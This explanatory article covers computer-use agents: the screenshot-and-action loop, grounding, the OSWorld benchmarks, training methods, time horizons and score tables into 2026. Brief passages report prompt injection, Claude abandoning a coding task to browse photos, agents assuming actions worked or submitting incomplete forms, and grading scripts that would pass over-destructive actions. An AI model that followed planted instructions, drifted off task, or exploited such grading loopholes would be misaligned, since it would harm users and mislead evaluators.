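# Computer-use agents: AI models that operate graphical interfaces and browsers

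## How a model operates a computer, and Anthropic's first release in October 2024

A computer-use agent is an AI model, together with the software around it, that operates a computer or browser through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The model receives a screenshot and outputs the next mouse or keyboard action, which ordinary software performs. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, released this ability to outside developers as a public beta on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) described Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the first frontier model to offer computer use in public beta.

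Models operate computers through the screen because most programs can't be controlled any other way. Some software has a programming interface, a set of commands that other programs can call, and using it is usually faster and safer than clicking. But much software has no such interface, or has one that covers only some of what the menus can do. Until 2024, developers mostly handled this by building a special tool for each task. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* presented the reverse approach, in which the model learns to use the programs people already have. Nearly all of these have a graphical interface made up of windows, buttons, menus and text fields, so a model that learned to use such interfaces could in principle operate most of them. The drawback is that the model has to find a button by sight, click it, and notice whether anything happened.

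### The loop

Anthropic released a model and some sample code. Claude ran on Anthropic's servers and the developer supplied the computer, as Willison (2024) noted on the day of the release in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*. The sample code started an isolated Linux desktop on the developer's machine. The entry *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* in the AI Agent Index, an independent catalogue of agents, therefore lists a language model with no surrounding system. The software that sends screenshots to the model and carries out the actions it requests is called the harness.

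Anthropic's 2025 developer documentation, *Computer use*, explains how the two work together, using the example of a user who wants a picture of a cat saved to the desktop.

1. The harness sends Claude the user's goal and a description of the tool: the available actions and the size of the screen in pixels.
2. Claude requests a screenshot. The harness captures the screen and returns the image.
3. Claude reasons about the image (there is a browser icon, and a browser is the way to find a picture) and outputs one action, for instance a left click at a given x and y.
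4. The harness turns that request into a real mouse click on the machine.
5. The harness returns the result, and a new screenshot shows Claude what has changed.
6. The cycle repeats until Claude replies in text without requesting an action, or until it reaches a limit on rounds that the developer has set to keep costs from running away.

A step is one round of observing the screen and acting. In every version of the tool, the model's basic actions were to take a screenshot, move the mouse, left-click at a point, type text, and press a key or key combination. The January 2025 version added dedicated scroll and wait actions. Before that, the built-in instructions, which Willison reproduced, told the model to take more screenshots if a program was slow to open. The newest version, documented in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, also lets Claude batch actions. Claude can request a click, some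 typing and a screenshot in one turn, and the harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure.

Claude requests each click and the developer's code carries it out, so the code can log the click, block it or require a person's approval first. This arrangement is slow because each step requires a new call to a large model.

### Finding the right pixel

Grounding is the task of finding the exact position on the screen of the item to be clicked. A model may correctly identify "Submit" as the button to press and still miss it. According to Willison, the most important new feature of the release was the ability to give the coordinates of a point in a screenshot, which earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do reliably. Anthropic had trained Claude to count how many pixels the cursor must move, across and down, to reach its target.

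The harness has a share in the work too, because the image that the model receives is often smaller than the real screen. Take a screen of 2560×1600 pixels. The harness shrinks the screenshot to 1280×800 before sending it, and the model, looking at the small image, places the button at (640, 300). To find the matching point on the real screen, the harness multiplies each coordinate by the ratio of the two sizes:

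- across: 640 × (2560 ÷ 1280) = 1280
- down: 300 × (1600 ÷ 800) = 600

It must therefore click at (1280, 600). If the developer forgets this calculation, the click lands at (640, 300) on the real screen, a quarter of the way across instead of halfway, where the button is. The error is small near the top left corner and grows with distance from it. Every click lands in the top left quarter of the screen, because the model's coordinates stop at 1280 and 800. The next screenshot shows the button still unpressed, and the model has no obvious way to determine why, since its answer was correct.

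Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) names a mismatch between the image and the coordinates as the main cause of missed clicks at high resolution. Anthropic's servers used to shrink oversized images without notice to the developer, so the mismatch could arise even in carefully written code. In October 2024 the company advised developers to keep the resolution at or below 1280×800. Correct scaling does not restore lost detail, however. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840×2160 display is about 5 pixels wide once the image has shrunk to 1280×720, which makes it hard to hit.

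### Screenshots and page structure

An agent can avoid some of this difficulty by reading the page structure, a text description of a page or window that the computer already holds. For a web page, this is the DOM, the tree of elements the browser uses to draw the page. For a desktop program, it is the accessibility tree, which exists to help screen readers and similar aids describe a window to disabled users. Each entry gives an element's type, name, state (such as ticked or unticked) and often its position. If an entry gives the position of a button named "Print", the agent doesn't need to recognise a small picture of a printer.

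The quality of the description depends on the program. Developers may leave elements unlabelled, and some programs provide no usable tree. A list of elements also conveys little about what a photograph or chart looks like. Size is another problem. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *OSWorld*, a test of agents on desktop tasks, that raw accessibility trees ran to millions of tokens, the small units in which models take in text and images. After heavy filtering, about 90% of single observations fit within roughly 6,000 tokens.

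A screenshot works with any program that a person can see, and Anthropic says one uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens with recent Claude models. The two counts come from different models and years, so their ratio is only approximate. A screenshot doesn't show content further down the page or behind another window, or anything that appears and disappears between captures.

In 2024, developers had not settled on either screenshots or the accessibility tree. *Agent S* (2024), an open agent released the same month as Anthropic's, used both and added text-recognition software to supplement the tree. Anthropic tested Claude with screenshots alone. It has since added a separate browser tool that reads and acts on the page itself, which it now says is better suited to work that stays inside web pages.

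### OSWorld, the test behind the scores

Research on agents that click through web pages goes back at least to *World of Bits*, which Tianlin Shi and colleagues published in 2017. Later tests, such as WebArena (2023), used realistic websites. Most of this work limited the agent to a browser and a reduced set of actions. Xie and colleagues extended the work to a whole desktop, and their test became the usual benchmark for computer use.

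OSWorld has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. They involve programs such as the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email client, the LibreOffice office suite and the GIMP image editor. Of these tasks, 268 use one program and 101 use several. Many come from forums, tutorials and help pages. Thirty are impossible, usually because the user asks for a feature that does not exist, and the agent earns credit on these by declaring failure.

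Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the test software restores to a saved state and sets up before the agent starts. In one task, a user wants help "getting rid of all the tracking things that Amazon might have saved". The agent has to understand that the user means cookies, the small records that websites leave in a browser. It must then find the right page in Chrome's settings, delete Amazon's entries and report that it has finished. A script then copies the cookie data out of the virtual machine, and a function checks whether Amazon's cookies are gone.

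The agent can take any route to the result, an advantage over older tests that compared an agent's moves with a single recorded demonstration. But this check covers only what the task asked for, so an agent that wiped every cookie in the browser would presumably pass as well. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their scripts do little to check for unnecessary damage and that they found no efficient way to detect it.

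The human score of 72.36% comes from computer science students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks before, so experts could score higher. The students' median time per task was about 112 seconds. They completed 85% of the tasks that take a person less than a minute, but only about half of those that take more than three minutes. Later scores also depend on the version of the test. According to the *OSWorld* project page, testers may drop eight tasks that rely on Google Drive, leaving 361. The project also released a repaired edition, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025.

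### Where the agents stood in 2024

All the scores below are for the original OSWorld.

| Tested in 2024 | Input | Step limit | Who ran the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | accessibility tree | 15 | Xie and colleagues | 12.24% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | screenshots | 15 | Xie and colleagues | 5.80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | screenshots | 15 | Anthropic | 14.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October), adjusted prompt | screenshots | 50 | Anthropic | 22.0% |

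The best agent in the original paper was OpenAI's GPT-4, which read the accessibility tree as text and did not see the screen. No model using screenshots alone reached a 6% success rate. Much of the trouble was grounding. In a sample of 550 failed attempts by agents built on GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, more than three quarters included inaccurate clicks, often after the model had written a sound plan. Adding the accessibility tree to the screenshot raised GPT-4V's success rate from 5.26% to 12.17% but lowered that of Google's Gemini Pro Vision from 5.80% to 3.48%. Xie and colleagues still expected screenshots alone to work better in the long run, because the trees were bulky and patchy.

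Claude's result six months later partly supported that view. Anthropic compared Claude's 14.9% with 7.8% for the next-best system in the screenshot-only category (7.7% in its research post). Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* reports a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 18.5% for Claude's score. The screenshot-only rival's score is well below that range, but GPT-4's 12.24%, achieved using the accessibility tree, is within it. The release clearly showed that a model working from screenshots had caught up with models that read a description of the screen, but not that agents in general had become much better at the tasks.

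Anthropic attributed the 22.0% to a larger allowance of steps in its announcement, but reported in the addendum that it had also optimised the prompt, the written instructions to the model. The published figures don't show how much each change contributed. Office tasks gained the most in relative terms, rising from 7.7% to 17.9%, while tasks spanning several programs rose only from 7.9% to 10.9%. People scored above 70% in every category. On operating-system tasks, the longer run scored lower, at 41.7% against 54.2%, but there are only 24 of these tasks, so the gap amounts to three tasks.

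Anthropic called the feature experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. Claude had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming. It worked from a series of still images of the screen, which Anthropic compared to a flipbook, so it could miss brief notifications. While staff were filming demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. In another session, it left a coding task to look through photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic also warned of prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in a page it reads.

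Anthropic said that Asana, Canva, Replit and other companies were already trying the feature on tasks of dozens or even hundreds of steps, but it published no success rates for that work. Anthropic later documented that Claude sometimes assumed an action had worked without checking, a fault that would matter a good deal in tasks that long. It recommended telling the model to take a screenshot after every step and judge the outcome before going on, and its current documentation gives similar advice.

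## 2025 to mid-2026: Operator, Project Mariner, open agents and the human score on short tasks

OpenAI released Operator, a finished consumer product, on 23 January 2025, three months after Anthropic gave developers a model and some sample code. Operator was available to US subscribers on ChatGPT's Pro plan and carried out tasks on websites in its own browser. Its model combined the vision of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a reward strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a loop much like Claude's, with written reasoning before each action. OpenAI credited this reasoning with helping the model keep track of intermediate steps and adapt to unexpected events. The model stops when the task appears finished or when it needs the user, for example to enter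 a password.

### Three tests and three very different scores

OpenAI published these results in January 2025. The OSWorld figures are for the original, unrepaired test.

| Test | Operator's model | Best earlier agent using only screen, mouse and keyboard | Best earlier web-browsing agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 38.1% | 22.0% | – | 72.4% |
| WebArena | 58.1% | 36.2% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
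| WebVoyager | 87.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% | – |

WebVoyager tests an agent on live websites such as Amazon, GitHub and Google Maps. In one task that OpenAI showed, the agent had to finish a grammar quiz on the Cambridge Dictionary site and report its score. WebArena uses imitation sites, including a shop, the shop's management pages and a forum, which the testers host themselves, so the pages stay the same between runs. OpenAI says the scores on the two tests differ because most WebVoyager tasks are relatively simple. OSWorld also tests agents on desktop programs. In OpenAI's trials, the model struggled with interfaces it had rarely seen in training and made many mistakes when editing text. OSWorld's desktop tasks involve a lot of unfamiliar interfaces and text editing, which probably explains part of the lower score.

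Operator's model scored far higher than other agents that worked purely through the screen, but on the browser tests it roughly matched specialised web agents, which had already reached 57.1% and 87.0%. Its OSWorld score rose as OpenAI allowed it more steps. A sample OSWorld prompt that OpenAI published included tips, such as to copy and paste rather than retype, and told the model not to ask for confirmation because nobody would be watching.

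OpenAI also ran a few everyday requests several times each, which gives a better idea of what users would have experienced. Operator added a seven-item shopping list to the Todoist app in all ten attempts, but found a Seattle townhouse that met a list of conditions in three out of ten. It found a London concert hall in three attempts out of ten, and in eight out of ten when the request specified the hours and suggested using the site's filters. These samples are tiny, but a user who wrote the more detailed request would have done some of the agent's work by locating the filters.

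### ChatGPT agent and Google's line

In July 2025 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's control of a browser with a research tool and the ability to run code, and in August it closed Operator. OpenAI then moved computer use from a special-purpose model into its main one. *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes GPT-5.4 as the company's first general-purpose model with computer use built in. The model can use a screenshot to decide where to click, or write code that controls the browser.

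Google announced Project Mariner in December 2024 as an experimental Chrome extension. In 2025 it moved Mariner onto virtual machines in the cloud, where the agent could work on several tasks at once. Google then added the technology to its Gemini products. In October 2025 it offered developers Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model meant mainly for browsers.

On 19 November 2026, Google gave its Gemini Mac app the ability to control other programs on the user's computer (Deutscher, 2026, *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini's Mac app*). At launch, only US subscribers to Google's paid AI plans could use the feature. Gemini works in a background window so the user can do something else, and it can carry out tasks that take dozens of actions. The user chooses which programs it may open and approves key actions. Two rival agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, can also work on a cloud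 virtual machine while the user's computer is offline.

### How developers train a computer-use model

The large companies publish little about how they train their agents, so open agents give the clearest view of the training. Developers use three main kinds of material: recordings of people using computers, data for grounding (locating the on-screen element an instruction refers to), and tasks that a script can grade.

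OpenCUA, an open agent from the University of Hong Kong and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, learned from about 22,600 recorded tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. Each recording captures a person's screen along with each click and keystroke. The agent learned to predict the person's next action from the screenshot and the steps so far. Its developers also had a model write out the reasoning behind the recorded steps.

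OpenCUA-32B scored far higher than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the general model from which it was trained. On OSWorld-Verified, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 3.9% in July 2025 with 100 steps, while OpenCUA-32B averaged 34.8% over three runs under the same limit. A 72-billion-parameter version of OpenCUA reached 45.0% in October. These figures come from the official results, which Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces. XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong maintains OSWorld and also helped to build OpenCUA, so it was evaluating its own model, but the gain over Qwen2.5-VL-32B is too large to be explained by small choices in the testing. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) attributes the success of OpenCUA and of ByteDance's UI-TARS models mainly to human recordings.

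Grounding data is simpler. Each example pairs a screenshot and a description, such as "the Save button", with the correct point on the screen. Developers can produce many examples automatically because the page structure often contains each element's position. Some agents use a general model to decide what to do and a separate, small model to find where to click. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 23.0% alone with 100 steps, and 51.0% when paired with Jedi-7B, a small model trained for grounding. The surrounding software also differed, so grounding may explain only part of the gain, but o3 evidently chose the right action far more often than it could carry it out alone.

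Recent general models need less of this help. ScreenSpot-Pro tests only grounding, a model's ability to find a target in a high-resolution screenshot of professional software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 2026 scores, without tools, of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI lists the Mythos score under Claude Fable 5, which it describes as the same model with more safeguards. A high score shows that a model can find a small target, but not that it can complete a task.

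With reinforcement learning, the model practices tasks on virtual machines as well as imitating people. A script like OSWorld's rewards each attempt that ends in the right result. Over many attempts, the model becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to rewards, including choices no person had demonstrated. A reward given only at the end provides little information about which of fifty clicks was the mistake, and XLANG Lab suggested also rewarding clear milestones where a task has them.

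UI-TARS-2, a ByteDance agent with published methods, relied heavily on reinforcement learning over many steps. It scored 53.1% on OSWorld-Verified in October 2025, compared with 27.1% for the first 72-billion-parameter UI-TARS model in July. ByteDance also changed the data and the model, so the difference can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

By April 2026, models with downloadable weights had reached the human score. One of these, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 73.1% in a single run that month. Holo3-35B-A3B, a much smaller specialised model from H Company, averaged 80.4% over two runs.

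### The repair of July 2025

Practice of this kind and tests both depend on a script that marks the results accurately. After OSWorld's release, several AI companies and other users reported about 300 faults in it. A team of about ten people spent two months on repairs, and XLANG Lab wrote that reliable rewards take more human effort than it had imagined.

Many of the faults came from websites that had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors. In other tasks the script was too narrow. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the script did not allow for both ways of treating the empty line between them. Another asked for a background that the code editor VS Code can't show by itself. The developers had marked this task as impossible, but agents found an extension that did it.

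XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the scripts and reworded tasks only when necessary, to keep old and new scores comparable. The research group Epoch AI describes a larger update that changed most of the task instructions, and found that about another 10% had changed since. The scores don't show how much easier or harder the test became. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28.0% on the original test when Anthropic ran it and 35.8% on the repaired one when XLANG Lab did. Operator's model fell from the 38.1% OpenAI reported to 31.3%. The testers used different harnesses and settings, which may have affected the scores as much as the repair did.

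One popular comparison mixes scores from two versions of OSWorld. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 matches flagship AI performance at one-fifth the cost* describes a nearly fivefold improvement in Claude's Sonnet models, from 14.9% in October 2024 to 72.5% in February 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* notes that the scores before Sonnet 4.5 are for the original OSWorld and the later ones are for OSWorld-Verified. The ratio between the two scores therefore means little, although the improvement is certainly large.

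### Past the human score

The scores below are all for OSWorld-Verified. "Official" means a result that the OSWorld team accepted as verified.

| Date | Agent | Score | Source of the result and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Operator's model | 31.3% | official; 50 steps, one run |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | official; 150 steps, may write code |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | official; picks from ten attempts |
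| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | Anthropic |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 85.0% | Anthropic; 100 steps, mean of five runs |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | official; 100 steps, one run |

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sets new records on professional benchmarks* (2026). It can be described as the first model from a major developer to pass the human score, 72.36%, by a visible margin. Many accounts treat it as the first to pass the score at all, but Agent S3 had done so three months earlier, by less than one task's worth, and needed ten attempts at each task. With one attempt and Claude Opus 4.5, Agent S3 averaged 66.0%. Sonnet 4.6 was level with the human score in February, and its official result in March was 72.1%.

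Even that margin depends on the settings. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4, it also raised the score of its previous model, GPT-5.3-Codex, from 64.7% to 74.0% by using a new setting that preserved the original resolution of the screenshots. GPT-5.4 scored only one point higher than this revised result.

Anthropic reports something similar in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. After fixing a fault in the zoom tool and raising the model's output limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens per turn, Anthropic retested the earlier Claude Mythos Preview and found that the score it had been reporting was too low. R&D World (2026) lists Mythos Preview at 85.4%, Fable 5 at 85.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. The first two are too close to rank. The company Intelligence Indeed had the highest official result in early August 2026, 90.2%,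 with an agent that can also write code.

The human score is less reliable than the model scores because it comes from students who worked on the unrepaired tasks in 2024. XLANG Lab and OpenAI both compare the new model scores with it. People would probably do better on the repaired tasks, since some of the students' failures must have come from faults in the test. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4.6 still lagged behind the most skilled people.

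### What a pass or a failure means

Epoch AI reviewed every task in a post-repair version of OSWorld. The median task, such as filling the background of an already open picture with green, needs about six actions, and only 12% of tasks need more than 20. About 15% need only a terminal, the window for typed commands, and in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with short programs. Agents sometimes do this even when their harness has no tool for running code. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4, for example, install a package for editing spreadsheets. A higher score may therefore reflect better programming as much as better use of the screen. Epoch AI also judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors.

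*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured one consequence of such errors. The study took 150 public records of runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, including 57 from OSWorld-Verified and 23 from WebArena. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, separately read each record, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers: the 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or its cause, and 30 on which they agreed. A majority vote settled the disputes.

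The benchmark's verdict was wrong in 23 of the 150 runs (15.3%). In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the script rejected the result (a false negative). In the other seven, the task was broken. For example, one OSWorld task asked for the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery information. Ten of the 57 OSWorld runs (17.5%) had wrong verdicts, of which eight were false negatives and two were on broken tasks.

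The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is wide, from 10.4% to 22.0%. The same formula gives roughly 10% to 29% for OSWorld. The judges also differed: among the 104 runs that all four judges examined, one group of people found 20.2% of the verdicts wrong, while Claude found 7.7% wrong.

The 17.5% rate applies only to failures, so it can't be added directly to an agent's score. An agent that scores 45% fails 55% of the tasks, and if 17.5% of those verdicts were wrong, its score would be about 10 points too low. For an agent that scores 86%, the same rate would add only about 2.5 points. The actual share of wrong verdicts is probably higher for the strongest agents, because tasks that nobody can pass make up more of their remaining failures.

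Dong and colleagues didn't check any passes, so their audit can't show whether scores are too low overall. Undeserved passes are possible. Epoch AI describes a task in which the user asks to zoom out of a spreadsheet "a little bit", but the script checks only that the zoom level has fallen. An agent that shrank the sheet to an unreadable 10% would pass.

Dong and colleagues also examined why agents failed in the 122 runs that were genuine failures. The most common cause, in 36 runs, was repeating an action that had no effect. In one run the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Clicking in the wrong place was the decisive error in only nine runs. Xie and colleagues found inaccurate clicks to be far more common in the failures they sampled in 2024, but they counted any such click, not only decisive ones.

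## Long tasks: time horizons and the results of 2026

The OSWorld tasks on which agents passed the human score take a person about two minutes. Much of the work people want to hand over, such as an expense claim or a visa application, takes an hour or more. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks progress on longer work with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time.

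### METR's time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve has this form:

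p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%. On METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6. With that value, a model with a horizon of one hour would succeed on about 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

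The horizon describes how hard the work is, not how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR's main suite consists mostly of self-contained software tasks that a program can grade, and METR warns that a two-hour horizon on these tasks does not mean an agent can do everything a person can do in two hours.

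In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. As of March 2025, the best horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were about 50 times shorter than those in software, mathematics and science, which mostly lay between 50 and 200 minutes. That puts computer use at a few minutes at most. Computer-use horizons were doubling about as fast as those in the other fields but were roughly two years behind. These estimates are rough, and METR's summary gives the gap as 40 to 100 times. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it assumed β was the same as for its software tasks and took the human times from the lengths of demonstrations.

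METR suggested that inaccurate clicking, which OSWorld's developers had reported in 2024, was one cause. It added that this might not explain the poor results on WebArena, where agents could read the page structure. Models have since become much better at clicking small targets, so the gap should have narrowed a good deal if inaccurate clicking was the main obstacle.

METR's later estimates cover software, so they don't settle the matter. METR put the horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at around 2 hours 17 minutes. On 8 May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The timing suggests the model's estimate was at or above that limit. The longest tasks in METR's original suite took people about 16 hours. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, few failures remain to show where its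 success rate drops to half, so small changes in the data can move the estimate by many hours.

For other kinds of work, METR still refers readers to the 2025 comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes METR's tests of that model, which covered open-ended research, a contest in training a small language model quickly, and conceptual arguments, but not screen-based work. There is therefore no good basis for applying the fiftyfold gap, which describes the models of March 2025, to those of late 2026.

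### How errors add up

A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, and a single error ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is rⁿ. Agents take about 30 steps per task on the original OSWorld. On OSWorld 2.0, the longer test from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 steps per task when it performed one action per step.

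- At 99% reliability per step, an agent completes 30 steps with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 74%.
- At the same reliability, it completes 318 steps with probability 0.99³¹⁸, or about 4%.
- To have even odds of completing 318 steps, it needs a reliability of 0.5^(1/318), or about 99.8% per step.

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.8% would raise the score on a short task from 74% to 94%, and on the long one from near zero to about 50%.

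In practice, many errors only add a step because the agent can correct them. If it misses a button, it can see in the next screenshot that nothing happened and click again. Errors also cluster in particular tasks. On software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Far more of the tasks would have mixed results if the outcome depended on independent errors at each step. Usually it depends on whether the model can do some essential part of the work.

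Claude Opus 4.8's scores provide a rough check on the formula. It scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, which at 30 steps per task implies a reliability of about 99.4% per step. On OSWorld 2.0 it averaged 190 steps when taking one action at a time, so the formula predicts it would complete about 32% of the tasks, but it completed 18.5%. The number of steps accounts for much of the drop in score, but the work in the longer tasks must also be harder.

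### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) is meant to test whole pieces of work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times the median of the original OSWorld, and almost 70% take longer than an hour. The tasks cover office work, video editing, engineering drawings and scientific software, and about two thirds require at least two programs or web services.

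Live websites had caused many of the faults in the original test, so the developers built 31 web services of their own, including an email inbox, a bank and a team chat. These let the test software control what happens during a task, for example by delivering a new message while the agent is working. An AI model playing the user can also answer questions from a fixed set of facts.

In one task the user asks for help submitting a reimbursement claim in a system called ExpenseFlow. The agent has to:

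- read the guidelines to find the account codes and the rules for attachments
- find receipts and tickets in the user's email and match them with charges at the bank
- recover the employee's personal details, which the request omits, from an earlier expense report
- take account of a new email that arrives partway through and changes the claim
- notice that some of the evidence is inconsistent and ask the user about it
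- check the completed form and submit it.

Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints each, and scripts check most of these against the final state of the machine. AI models judge what scripts can't, such as whether an email suits its context, and their judgments account for about 12% of the total score. Strict completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average credit earned for checkpoints, whether or not the agent finished the task. A claim that is correct except for one account code would earn most of the partial credit but count as a failure under strict completion.

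Two people completed each task to check that it was possible and that the grading was fair. About 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned the software by reading tutorials and documentation and by trying it out. Only a few came from interviews with professionals, so the tasks resemble professional work but are not a representative sample of it.

These are the main results from June 2026, with a limit of 500 steps. Costs and steps are averages per task.

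| Model | Actions per step | Strict completion | Partial score | Cost | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | several | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | 103 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | one | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76 | 191 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | several | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | one | 13.9% | 49.1% | $36 | 318 |
| GPT-5.5 | several | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | one | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 | 253 |
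| Kimi 2.6 | one | 4.6% | 22.1% | $7 | 179 |

The leading models earned about half the available credit but finished at most a fifth of the tasks. Dividing the cost by the completion rate gives about $350 per finished task for Opus 4.8, and a little under $200 for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. These figures exclude the time a person would need to check which tasks had succeeded. GPT-5.5 finished about the same share of tasks whether it was allowed 150, 300 or 500 steps.

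Completion rates fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison finished more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none finished a longer one. Since completion rates were well below 50% even in the shortest group, these models had no measurable 50% time horizon of 45 minutes or more on this kind of work.

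The time a task takes a person is also a poorer guide to its difficulty for agents here than in software. Of the tasks a person can do in under 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. One reason is timing. In a hotel-booking task, an advertisement that a person would close without thinking drifts across the page. The agent finds the close button in its screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

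### Why the agents failed

XLANG Lab and its collaborators read the agents' runs and concluded that most failures happened because the agents lost track of what the task required, and had little to do with clicking or writing code. Some agents forgot a file format or a naming rule the user had given at the start. In a purchasing task, a chat message overrode an earlier rule while the agent was reading a different request, and a later message changed the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents often continued with their original plan despite these changes.

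Other agents guessed when they should have asked. When an application for a student-exchange visa form lacked some financial evidence, the weaker models submitted it incomplete instead of asking the simulated user. On the reimbursement task, agents read the rules, compared the bank charges and submitted a claim, but the claim could still contain wrong fields or lack documents. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes these failures partly to memory. Over hundreds of steps, agents kept facts only in their running reasoning and had lost the exact amounts by the time they needed them.

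Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from errors and repairing them, even though the agents failed at least four fifths of the tasks. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. Repair is the main way an agent can still complete a long task after a mistake, so improving it would probably raise completion rates the most. The analysis doesn't prove this, because nobody tested the same model with different amounts of checking.

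### Scores from September to December 2026

Scores rose quickly over the following months, but a release in August 2026 changed both the tasks and the grading. Some companies report results only for an offline subset, the tasks that work without internet access. Epoch AI charts strict completion, while Steel.dev, a website that tracks benchmark results, ranks agents by partial score. The table groups results from similar conditions.

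| Conditions | Model | Tested by | Strict completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August release with further fixes | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 36.1% | 72.9% |
| August release, offline subset | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 72.6% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | OSWorld 2.0 team | – | 70.2% |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | – | 69.2% |
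| | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | – | 65.7% |
| Snorkel AI's own runs | Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |

Anthropic used the August release with the benchmark team's later corrections, and added its own fixes to task setup and grading, which it reported to the team. It reran the two older models in the same way, so its three results can be compared. The Fable scores may be slightly low, because Anthropic scored a task as zero whenever the model's safeguards interrupted it.

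Test conditions made a large difference to Claude Opus 5's scores. When Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, ran the test, Opus 5 had a partial score of 68.3% and a strict score of 31.4%. In Anthropic's rerun, the scores were 75.4% and 39.6%. Both differences are several times larger than Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5. The fixes may well have made the test more accurate, but they mean that Fable 5.1's 77.9% cannot be compared directly with GPT-6 Astra's 72.6%.

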